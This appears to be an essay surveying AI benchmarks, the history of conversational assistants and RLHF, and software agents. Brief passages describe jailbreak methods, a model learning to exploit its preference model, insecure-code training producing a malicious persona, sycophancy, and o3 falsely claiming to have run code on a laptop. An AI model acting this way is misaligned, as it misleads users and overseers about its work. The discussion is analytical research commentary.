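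Benchmarks had also helped deep learning when it was unpopular. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher interviewed for *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls a stigma around deep learning that only striking results on a familiar test could overcome. That test was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and Wilson thinks the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning without it. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because practitioners broke the statisticians' rule of keeping test data locked away and the method worked anyway.

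Hardware and money also help explain the decline of other methods. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its day, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Deep learning suited the fast chips that had become available, and technology companies invested heavily in computing and data. Koch and Peterson accept both explanations and describe them as reinforcing the effect of benchmarks. They are probably right, but this makes the separate effect of benchmarks hard to estimate. If the field had also scored energy use and researchers had still built ever-larger networks, hardware and money would look like the stronger causes.

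Benchmarking grew out of narrower goals than general intelligence. DARPA wanted machines that could transcribe speech, and it chose benchmarks because they made progress easy to measure. The goal of general intelligence changed what people took a score to mean. In speech recognition, a better score had meant a better speech recogniser, but Microsoft could present a better score on SuperGLUE as a step towards general AI.

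### ARC-AGI and the ability to learn

The goal of AGI did determine the design of one family of benchmarks. The AI researcher François Chollet thought that skill was the wrong thing to measure, since a developer can produce almost any skill in a system with enough training. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were. By this definition, somebody who plays decent chess after ten games shows more intelligence than somebody who needs ten thousand.

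This is the most serious answer to Raji and colleagues, because it requires tasks that the test-taker has never practised rather than a sample of every human skill. In the first version, ARC-AGI-1, each task consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker works out what rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be that every shape with a hole in it turns red. The tasks need no language, only basic ideas about objects and geometry, and people take about 30 seconds on each. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that language models made little progress on these tasks, even as the models grew larger, until developers trained them to reason at length before answering.

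The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, then ran into a new problem. A developer can have a model invent puzzles like the benchmark's, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results, millions of times. The foundation believes this happened, by accident or on purpose, with both ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. While solving a puzzle that contained only numbers, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although nobody had told it which colours the numbers stood for or that the puzzle came from ARC-AGI.

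ARC-AGI-3, released in early 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and gets no instructions, so it has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The foundation keeps most of the games private and deliberately made these different from the public ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists exploration, planning and memory among the abilities the new format was meant to require.

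To score a program on a level, the foundation divides the number of actions people need by the number the program needs and squares the result. If people need 10 actions and a program needs 100, the program gets (10/100)², or 1 percent. The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, with later levels counting for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last. Suppose a program needs as many actions as people on each of the first three levels, needs twice as many on the fourth, and never finishes the fifth. Its level scores are 1, 1, 1, ¼ and 0, so its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × ¼ + 0)/15, or about 47 percent.

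The human baseline is less demanding than it sounds. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation could keep a game if at least two of them finished it. Its statement that humans can solve all the games therefore means that some people can solve each one, though a typical person might fail many. The baseline number of actions for each level also comes only from people who completed that level. Programs also have an advantage because they can reason for as long as they like between actions without losing points.

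### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, every leading model scored below 1 percent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 percent depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the benchmark's games. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the higher figure and said that the model "saturates" the benchmark.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the two harnesses differ. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The second harness, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it gets long.

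The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so a fair comparison has to use the same setting for both.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapter adds about 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. With the adapter, the lowest score is close to 97 percent. Astra therefore probably failed with the standard harness more because it lost track of its earlier reasoning than because it could not work out the games.

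Which score is better depends on the question. The standard harness treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. But the adapter is closer to the conditions for the human testers, who remembered their earlier thoughts. It also gives no hints about the games, unlike the handmade harnesses that the foundation had excluded from its official ranking. One of those harnesses raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game and left it at 0 on another.

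With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games, and it acknowledges that Astra has overtaken them. But the run that scored 99.9 percent cost almost $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games, compared with about $13 per game attempted for a human tester.

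ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike much of life. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related concern, that the ARC-AGI tests may measure a talent for one class of puzzle. ARC Prize designed the games to test reasoning, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) concludes that perception matters more than planning. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation. It says it targets the remaining gap between AI and AGI, and it makes a new test as machines close that gap. This helps direct research, but it also means that passing any one version can't show that AGI has arrived.

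### High scores and real work

One way to check a benchmark is to see whether it predicts performance on something else. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 on this index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164, although Fable led on software engineering by 167 to 164.

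Epoch then gave models its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) offer three reasons why models might do better on benchmarks than on such work. Test makers often set the difficulty by what earlier AI could do, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test.

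Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with an average score of 65 percent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the November round, in which none of six models met the employee standard. The six included the two models that top Epoch's index, so a high place on the index did not guarantee that a model could do the staff's work well enough.

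Epoch is one small organisation, however, and its work is unusual. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology, but called it bad at software engineering. They left out fields such as government and real estate because they wanted to track the work where advanced AI is most valuable. Freelance projects are even harder for AI. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best result so far was from Claude Fable 5, which matched or beat a paid professional on 15.8 percent of projects. A single score for general ability hides these differences, which are what an employer most needs to know.

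### Safety scores that follow ability

Safety researchers use benchmarks too, and on some of them a model scores higher just by being more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how common this is. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, then calculated the single factor that accounted for the most variation in those scores, about 71 percent. They treated this factor as each model's general ability and compared the models' ranking on it with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are the same, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other.

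| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
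| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ordinary ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so the first three safety tests in the table are hard to tell apart from them. Ren and colleagues found this pattern in about half of the safety benchmarks they examined. They warn that a company can train a larger model and present the resulting rise in these scores as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing."

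A safety score can also reward ability, as some tests of calibration do. Calibration is how well a system's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose two weather forecasters work in a town where it rains on half of all days. The first always gives a 50 percent chance of rain and is perfectly calibrated. The second gives 95 percent on half the days, when it rains 85 percent of the time, and 5 percent on the others, when it rains 15 percent of the time. The second is overconfident. A common measure, the Brier score, adds the squared error in confidence to a penalty for leaving the outcome uncertain, and lower is better. The first forecaster gets 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the second gets 0.1² + 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1375. The second scores better despite being overconfident because they know more about the weather. Among chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5 percent with accuracy,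 compared with 20.1 percent for a measure that counts only the error in confidence.

Some of these tests came from research on imagined superhuman machines. Scalable oversight is the study of how people could supervise AI whose actions they can't fully evaluate. Its researchers used GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, to rehearse that situation. GPQA scores had a 77.7 percent correlation with models' general ability. Ren and colleagues complain that much of the work using such tests became ordinary efforts to get more answers right.

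A quality that correlates highly with ability can still matter, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in that respect, whatever the cause. But a high correlation suggests that the problem may shrink as models improve, so safety researchers might do more good on problems that stay or get worse, such as sycophancy. That advice assumes the test captures the quality it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues later found that alignment benchmarks often target qualities with contested definitions, such as harmlessness. The correlations also describe the models of 2024 and may have changed. Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers report the correlation with ability for every new safety benchmark and check it again as training methods change.

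## The conversational assistant

Some of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues compared make sense only for an AI that people talk to. One measures resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around an AI's safeguards), and another measures sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Much of this idea of AI as a conversational assistant comes from a few thousand words of invented dialogue that two researchers wrote in 2021.

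A conversational assistant differs from a search engine, which returns documents for the user to read, and from an autonomous agent, which keeps working after the user stops typing. It also differs from its underlying language model, which continues whatever text it receives and needs no user. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) show this difference with Claude Opus 4.6, made by their employer, Anthropic. They entered a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that marks a conversation. The model treated the request as a line in a programming file and filled in the rest of the file.

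### The helper before language models

People imagined the conversational assistant long before anyone could build a good one. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, a program that picked keywords out of what a person typed and turned them into a reply, often a question. In its best-known version it played a psychotherapist, a role that required almost no knowledge of the world. Weizenbaum was disturbed that people confided in it so readily. Apple's 1987 film *Knowledge Navigator* showed a much more capable assistant, but there was no working program behind it. In the film, a professor talks to an assistant that appears as a man in a bow tie on the screen of a folding computer. It finds articles for him, keeps his calendar and takes his calls.

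From 2003 DARPA paid SRI and other institutions to build CALO, an office assistant that would learn its user's habits. SRI then set up a company to make Siri, a phone assistant, and Apple bought the company in 2010. This sequence fits van Lente's account of promises well, because the idea of a helper attracted money for research and the research led to a product. Siri's makers had to prepare it for each kind of task, such as setting an alarm or finding a restaurant, whereas a language model could continue text on any subject.

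### Fourteen invented conversations

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic first turned a text predictor into an assistant without retraining it. Two of them wrote 14 fictional conversations between a person and an AI assistant, about 4,600 words in total. They placed these conversations before a user's question and let the model continue the text. The assistant was polite, helpful and accurate in every conversation, so the most probable continuation was another reply in the same manner.

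The model would also have written the user's next line, so the software stopped it when it produced the label for the user's turn. When the researchers measured how toxic the model's text was, letting it write the user's lines too made the text look much less toxic, because the invented user typically thanked the assistant. This effect was larger than the prompt's effect, which they were trying to measure.

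"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" defines an aligned AI as one that is helpful, honest and harmless, or HHH. A helpful assistant attempts the task efficiently and asks for details it needs. An honest one gives accurate information with the right degree of confidence and doesn't misrepresent its own abilities. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory replies and politely declines to help with dangerous acts. Askell and colleagues chose these words partly because they are simple and memorable, and admitted that all three are somewhat subjective.

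The assistant refused nothing in the 14 conversations, but the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour, so from the beginning they showed traits that nobody had written into the character. The researchers attributed this avoidance to the "personality" that the prompt conveyed.

A long prompt takes up space that the conversation could use, so the researchers also trained its effect into the model, a method they called context distillation. It minimises

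*L*(*θ*) = *D*(*p*₀(*X* | *C*) ‖ *p*_*θ*(*X*)).

Here *C* is the prompt, *X* is other text, and *p*₀ and *p*_*θ* give the predictions of the original and new models. *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's predictions are from the original's. Training therefore pushes the new model to predict without the prompt what the original model predicted with it. Training on the prompt itself would instead make the model more likely to produce the prompt. For example, a model that has just read the numbers from 1 to 63 gives a very high probability to 64, while a model trained on that list gives a high probability to the whole list, not to starting at 64.

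The researchers wrote about 200 pairs of replies and checked whether the model rated the better one higher. Larger models did better, and the prompt strengthened this trend. Contractors also judged about 6,000 pairs of replies from different models in live conversations. Ratings rose steadily with size up to 13 billion parameters, then barely changed up to 52 billion. Askell and colleagues attributed the plateau to the contractors, who had only brief instructions and a reason to finish quickly. A version with one example conversation did worse than the version with all 14, and contractors preferred the full prompt to the distilled model about 53 percent of the time. The contractors never compared these models with one that had no prompt, because it would probably not have kept to the form of a conversation, so their choices can't show how much better the assistant was than the bare predictor.

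The prompt was least convincing on honesty. The models got their best scores on the honesty questions but made things up when people questioned them freely. Askell and colleagues worried that a prompted model would only imitate an honest expert, for instance by implying that it could book a flight. Their own programming test had the same flaw, because they began the assistant's reply with a false claim that it had tested the function itself.

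### Learning from people's choices

Training from human feedback lets a model learn from judgements of its own replies, where a prompt can only point to behaviour like that in its training text. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had introduced the method in 2017 to teach programs tasks such as a simulated backflip, which people can recognise more easily than they can specify. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied it to Anthropic's assistant in four steps:

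1. Crowdworkers asked the model for help with any text-based task. At each turn they saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one.
2. The researchers trained a second model, the preference model, to give higher scores to the replies that people chose.
3. The assistant then practised by reinforcement learning, with the preference model's score as its reward.
4. The improved assistant went back to the crowdworkers, roughly every week, and their new choices updated both models.

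In the usual version of the second step, the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))), where *r* is a reply's score. If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the model predicts people will choose A about 88 percent of the time. When someone chooses B, training moves the scores closer together. Elo ratings in chess use almost the same formula, and both Anthropic papers ranked their models with Elo ratings.

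For harmlessness, Bai and colleagues used red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults. They asked crowdworkers to provoke bad replies, for example by requesting help with a bank robbery, and to choose the worse of two replies. Preference models trained mainly on either the helpfulness or the harmlessness choices did much worse than chance on the other set, because a reply that helps a robber is both helpful and harmful. A model trained on both sets could learn to help with most requests and decline some. The researchers mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, so in practice the crowdworkers' choices defined the ideals of 2021.

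The preference model is an imperfect substitute for those strangers. Bai and colleagues split their data, trained a preference model on each half, and used only one of the models to reward the assistant. The two models broadly agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for rewards scored the assistant higher than the other did, so the assistant was learning to raise its score from that particular model.

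OpenAI's InstructGPT, also from 2022, used a similar method. Contractors first wrote good answers for the model to imitate and then ranked answers it produced. They preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Bai and colleagues point out that InstructGPT had no separate training for harmlessness. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let the public use a character that had mostly appeared in research papers. Its trainers had written conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant.

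### What the imagined future contributed

Askell and colleagues gave reasons for their design that concerned models far more capable than the ones they had. Like some of the researchers most worried about alignment, they worried that extremely capable AI would pose a different kind of problem from existing systems. They wanted to align a present-day assistant first and then see what changed as models grew. They wrote that repeated failure would be a persuasive argument for more caution in building larger models.

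Several features of the assistant fit this plan. It had to accept any text-based request, so that people could look for failures in any way they liked. Ideally it would also be honest about its own internal state, which few people would expect of a search engine. The researchers considered a fourth H, "handleable", meaning that the assistant always responds to feedback and carries out instructions as people intended them. They compared this to corrigibility, alignment theorists' term for an AI's willingness to accept correction. They thought "handleable" was a good candidate but left it off the list.

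Google trained LaMDA, a large language model for conversation, at about the same time. Bai and colleagues described its goals as interesting, helpful, factually grounded and safe dialogue. Google had worked on chatbots for years and didn't need to imagine a much more powerful AI to want these things. The conversational format and the concern about offensive replies would therefore probably have arisen without that idea. The imagined future AI mattered more for the assistant's unlimited range, its honesty about itself and its role as a rehearsal for more powerful systems. Commercial interest also favored such an assistant, since Bai and colleagues expected aligned models to be more user-friendly and easier to deploy.

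### A character with little in it

*The void* (2025), an essay by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, was the most influential criticism of this history. It argued that the assistant began as a fictional character whom its creators had barely described. A text predictor works partly by inferring what sort of person wrote a text. In 2021 it had many examples of journalists and forum users to draw on, but none of a capable, general AI assistant, because no such assistant existed. "Helpful, honest and harmless" describes how the character should treat people but leaves out nearly everything else, such as what it enjoys or why it wants to help. The model has to fill in the rest, and later models can also draw on what people have written about earlier ones.

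The essay *alignment fine tuning is character writing* gives a small example of how a model fills such gaps. Its author gave language models a 300-word description of a character from a story and asked them to reply as she would. The description mentioned that she was half French, and in her first reply she began talking about wine and cheese, though nothing in the conversation had prompted it.

The published record largely supports nostalgebraist's history. Askell and colleagues reported that they wrote their prompt ad hoc, before they had any tests for it, and that the model avoided harms the prompt never mentioned. It is less clear whether this makes the assistant unusual. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that people also begin with a vague idea of themselves, as when a child wants to be polite before knowing exactly what politeness involves and works it out later.

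Another reader, Chris Leong, pointed out that developers now write much more detailed specifications, which leave less of a void. Anthropic has since written a constitution for Claude, a long description of the character it wants Claude to have. These specifications weaken the essay as a description of current assistants, though not as an account of how they began. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed with most of the essay but doubted that stories about dangerous AI would have much effect after later training.

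### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues start from a similar idea but draw more hopeful conclusions. In their model, a language model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, as it learns to predict text. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They do not claim that this idea is original. The RLHF Book, a textbook on training from human feedback, identifies the same idea in a January 2023 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that such training leaves a simulator playing only "one character, the HHH Assistant."

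Some of the evidence comes from how training in one area affects behaviour in another. Models trained to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people. The same training didn't have this effect when the user's prompt explicitly asked for insecure code. The persona selection model explains both results. Someone who slips flaws into a client's program is probably malicious, so the training makes a malicious character more likely, whereas someone who writes flawed code on request is only following instructions.

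Assistants also describe themselves with human details that no developer would have chosen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained a craving for sugar by referring to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Like the wine and cheese, the blazer is a stock detail that a writer with too little information might supply.

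Evidence from inside the models is harder to explain in other ways. Researchers found a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to behaving like the Assistant. They found the same direction in the model before its assistant training, when it corresponded to helpful, professional human characters. When they pushed the activity the other way, the model seemed to stop identifying as an AI assistant. This counts against the strongest reading of *the void*, because assistant training could build on what the model had learned from a great deal of text by and about consultants, librarians and other people whose job is to help.

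However, the persona model is hard to refute. Assistants have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and have miscounted the letters in "strawberry", mistakes that few educated people would make. Marks and colleagues explain such cases as the failures of a limited author who is trying to write a competent character. That may be correct, but if human-like behaviour counts as support and strange behaviour is blamed on the author's limits, few results could count against the model. They do say that it would count against the model if text in the character's lines served a purpose other than portraying the character, such as carrying a hidden message.

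Marks and colleagues are also unsure how complete their explanatory model is. The possibilities range from a language model that is a neutral simulator, with every goal belonging to the character, to one that has alien goals of its own and uses the character as a mask. The result of one experiment falls between these extremes. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promised to toss a coin and assign a pleasant task for heads or a harmful one for tails. They had the model continue the user's message instead of replying as the Assistant. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Before assistant training, the same model gave the two outcomes roughly equal chances across many versions of the experiment. The Assistant's preferences had affected text written in the user's voice. Marks and colleagues add that much longer training might create goals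 that don't belong to any persona, although they had not noticed their explanatory model becoming less useful during 2025, when such training increased greatly.

### Problems between one user and one helper

Picturing a user asking a helper for something makes certain dangers easy to notice. The user may want help with a crime, so harmful requests become a safety problem. Because the helper acts only by replying, refusal is the obvious remedy. However, as Bai and colleagues noted, too much concern with harm produces replies that are safe but don't meet the person's needs.

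When an assistant refuses some requests, people try to get around the refusals. These attempts, called jailbreaks, often rely on wording, such as presenting a forbidden request as part of a story. Some researchers have used automated search to find near-gibberish strings that make a model begin its reply as if agreeing. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model then complies because replies that begin with agreement usually continue that way. The problem would be quite different for a machine that took no requests from the public.

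Sycophancy arises because the person receiving the help often judges it too. Anthropic studied conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance and found sycophantic behaviour in 9 percent of them. Willison quotes higher figures of 25 percent for conversations about relationships and 38 percent for those about spirituality. On these subjects, users can't easily check an answer and may badly want a particular one.

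Readers of *the void* disagreed about where sycophancy comes from. One blamed reinforcement learning, since people reward agreement. Another answered that studies had found sycophancy in models before that stage, and that reinforcement learning increased it only slightly. A third pointed out that OpenAI had withdrawn an excessively flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025 and had attributed the problem largely to changes in its training. Text predictors are trained on plenty of flattery, and rewarding replies that please users encourages more of it. The first commenter's later conclusion therefore seems fair, that most models are sycophantic to begin with and further training makes some kinds of sycophancy worse in some models.

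Developers of a conversational assistant, unlike developers of a search engine, have to treat character as a safety problem, because the same character appears in every conversation. Marks and colleagues warn that if an assistant that sometimes expresses frustration is trained to deny having any feelings, the model may infer a character who has feelings and hides them, which might make it more willing to deceive in other matters. For the same reason, they argue that an assistant with confidential instructions should decline to discuss them instead of pretending that they don't exist.

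### What one conversation leaves out

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue that AI safety has overlooked two dangers that build up over time, addiction and deskilling (the loss of abilities that people stop using). They found little about either in the technical documents of leading AI companies or in papers at the main AI conferences. They connect this neglect partly with the helpful, honest and harmless framework, under which companies try to reduce a range of harms while keeping the assistant useful, and generally regard user engagement as good.

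Suppose a student asks an assistant to write one essay a week for a year. Each essay is accurate and inoffensive, and a rater who compared two versions would sensibly choose the better one. By the end of the year, the student may be unable to write an essay alone. No single conversation is harmful, so the rater would have nothing to object to and the preference model would not give the essays low scores.

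Chalkidis and Søgaard review two surveys, with more than 300 and more than 600 participants, that linked reliance on AI to less critical thinking, but people who dislike thinking hard may use AI more. The experiments they review are more informative. In a trial with almost 1,000 consultants, those with AI did better at unfamiliar data science tasks but worse on technical questions about the skills involved. In another, 52 novice programmers learned a new task with or without AI, and those who had it understood the code less well and were worse at finding errors. These trials show that people learn less when AI does the work, which differs from losing a skill they already had.

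A study of doctors who perform colonoscopies comes closer to showing deskilling. After regularly working with an AI's help, they did worse without it. That AI was a specialised medical tool, not a conversational assistant. People can evidently lose skills to many kinds of automation, so conversational assistants didn't create the danger, though they may have spread it to more kinds of work.

Effects on people outside the conversation are also easy to miss. Askell and colleagues recognised that helping one person may harm another, and that no AI can be perfectly aligned with two people who want different things. In their example, a user wants help building a bomb, and the conflict is visible in the request. Other conflicts appear only when many people ask for the same thing, so a rater who sees one response at a time can't detect them. An excellent cover letter from an assistant helps a single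 job applicant, but if every applicant gets one, the employer can no longer learn much from cover letters, and applicants who write well lose their advantage.

Chalkidis and Søgaard offer five explanations for the neglect, based largely on their own impressions. Companies first address the harms that the law covers and those that put customers off. Offensive text is easier to identify than a slow decline in memory, and studying it produces results sooner. Academic researchers also tend to follow the companies, which have more money and computing power. None of these explanations depends on an imagined endpoint. But the picture of the assistant probably affects what looks easy to measure, because it makes a single reply seem the natural thing to score.

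The original idea of helpfulness was broad enough to cover these dangers. In an appendix, Askell and colleagues described a helpful assistant as one that always tries to do what is in people's best interests, which surely include keeping their skills. Researchers narrowed the idea when they turned it into a choice between two replies.

Chalkidis and Søgaard propose training assistants to involve the user more. They asked the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 for a recipe, and it immediately gave a long answer. When they told it to encourage reflection, it asked questions that made the user think about the request. A cook in a hurry may reasonably prefer the immediate answer, so a sensible design would have to distinguish such users from those who want to learn to cook. Chalkidis and Søgaard also want assistants to sometimes encourage people to stop using them. They see no obvious commercial reason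 for companies to do this, so they call for regulation and public information.

### What wide use brought to light

Defenders of the assistant can answer that it exposed failures no theory had specified. Askell and colleagues had hoped for this. They thought progress and failure in alignment might remain unclear until people could question a general assistant however they liked. Earlier work had mostly dealt with specialised systems or isolated parts of the problem, or had been speculative.

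Users and testers soon found failures that would have been hard to predict from first principles. OpenAI's model o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and described mistakes it had supposedly made while copying numbers from the screen. An alignment theorist in 2015 might have predicted that an AI would lie to achieve a goal, but would have been unlikely to predict that it would claim to have used a laptop. These errors matter because people rely on assistants' accounts of what they have done, and reasoning about an ideal agent would not have revealed how often such failures occur.

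Wide use also showed what people wanted from an assistant. The researchers of 2021 had pictured someone who needed help with a text-based task. By mid-2025 ChatGPT had 700 million users, and about 70 percent of its traffic was unrelated to work, according to research with OpenAI that Chalkidis and Søgaard cite. A separate survey of uses ranked therapy and companionship first, but it relied mainly on anonymous Reddit posts, where people may be more inclined to discuss these uses.

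The evidence on dependence came partly from this popularity. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab worked with OpenAI to follow nearly 1,000 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who spent more time with it were lonelier, saw less of other people and depended on it more emotionally. Lonely people may seek out a chatbot, so time with ChatGPT need not have caused the loneliness. Researchers could not have run the study on a character that existed only in a prompt, and its results concern a slow harm that people can't detect by comparing two replies.

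## The autonomous agent and the automated AI researcher

Unlike a conversational assistant, an autonomous agent keeps working without waiting for the user's next message. SRI's robot Shakey was an early attempt to build one, but software agents became a separate research field only in the 1990s. AI companies are now also trying to build agents that do AI research.

### Degrees of agency

In a 1995 survey, the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings described an agent as a system that works without direct human intervention, responds to changes around it, takes the initiative in pursuing its goals, and communicates with other agents or people. They also noted a stronger usage, in which researchers describe the system in terms of beliefs, desires and other mental states. Neither usage sharply separates agents from other systems, so it is more useful to ask how far a system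 pursues a goal, how much it does unprompted and how long it can work without a person.

| System | Goal-pursuit | Initiative | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Keeps a room at one temperature | Acts whenever the temperature changes | Runs for years |
| Chess program | Plans many moves ahead to win | Moves only on its turn | Needs no help, but only within a game |
| Coding system | Works through many steps towards whatever goal the user types | Chooses its own steps, but usually waits for a task | Runs for hours, within the permissions it has |

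The thermostat is the most agent-like of the three if judged only on initiative and independence. Nobody worries about it because it has one goal, one measurement and two possible actions. The coding system accepts almost any goal a person can put into words, and it can do most of what a programmer can do at a keyboard. Its independence depends on its settings. The same model is closer to a tool if it must ask before running each command, and closer to an agent if its user lets it run overnight.

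### Delegation or direct control

Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory wanted people to hand tasks over to software agents, while Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland wanted people to stay in control and work with better visual tools. They debated this at two conferences in early 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

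Maes described a software agent as a program that knows its user's habits and interests, takes the initiative, keeps running while the user does other things, and adapts as the user's interests change. She compared it to a travel agent who knows a client's preferences and books tickets for them. She argued that people would need to delegate tasks to such agents because the Web changed constantly and had no order, most new users had no training, and everyone had more to keep track of.

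Her group built several agents. Letizia tracked the Web pages a person visited, picked out keywords, and searched ahead through the links for other pages they might like. Kasbah was a marketplace where agents bought and sold second-hand goods. A student could tell an agent to sell a U2 album for $12, to go no lower than $9, and to wait until the end of two months before cutting the price. Kasbah's agents were more independent than Letizia, which could only make suggestions.

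Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the effect at once and can undo it. His FilmFinder showed 1,500 films as coloured dots, which the user narrowed down with sliders. In another project, his team plotted the cases of 4,700 young offenders and noticed odd lines that looked like a bug. Each line turned out to be a group arrested on the same day in a drug raid. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern that the eye picks up in a tenth of a second. His doubt was reasonable for agents that matched keywords, but it applies less strongly to a language model that can look for patterns nobody specified.

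Shneiderman cared most about responsibility. Maes had called his autofocus camera a sort of agent, and someone used it to photograph their debate. Almost every picture was out of focus because the camera had focused on a poster behind them. Shneiderman blamed the photographer, himself for not explaining the camera, and perhaps the manufacturer. Maes thought people should be responsible for their agents, but she didn't think the problem was special to agents, since it arises with any software.

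Shneiderman also made an early version of the complaint that an imagined endpoint narrows research. He argued that the idea of an intelligent agent limits designers' imagination and leads them to neglect the interface. He said that the organisers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include supervising agents, or interfaces for programming them, among its topics. An AI researcher had told him that thirty years of work on planning had come to almost nothing because the designers ignored the interface, and users immediately wanted to change settings they couldn't reach. Both stories come second-hand from an opponent, but the conference story is specific, and Maes didn't dispute it in the published excerpts. She replied that agent researchers were learning to take users' understanding and control seriously. She had chosen tasks where mistakes did little harm, such as suggesting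 a web page, so her projects gave her little reason to study serious failures.

The two positions soon moved closer together. Maes said from the start that agents complemented direct manipulation, and Shneiderman praised Firefly, her company's entertainment recommendation service. He pointed out that its website never used the word "agents", although the company had once been called Agents, Inc. Eric Horvitz later proposed principles for combining automation with direct manipulation and illustrated them with Lookout, a program for scheduling meetings. Shneiderman's forecast about conversational interfaces held up less well. He thought that human-like interfaces, including the one in Apple's *Knowledge Navigator*, had no future.

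### From games to language models

In reinforcement learning, as in Legg and Hutter's formula, an agent is anything that acts to collect rewards. DeepMind and OpenAI built the game-playing programs of the 2010s in pursuit of this kind of agent, and other researchers built simulated worlds to train such agents in. The AGI Society still lists Atari games among the established tests of general learning.

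These researchers set aside the user. The score in a game defines the goal, so nobody has to explain what they want, interrupt the program halfway or take responsibility for the result. The questions that Maes and Shneiderman had argued about hardly arose. Researchers trained programs to act rather than to label pictures because they wanted to build an agent, but they probably used games because games were convenient, which was also part of the reason DeepMind used Atari games.

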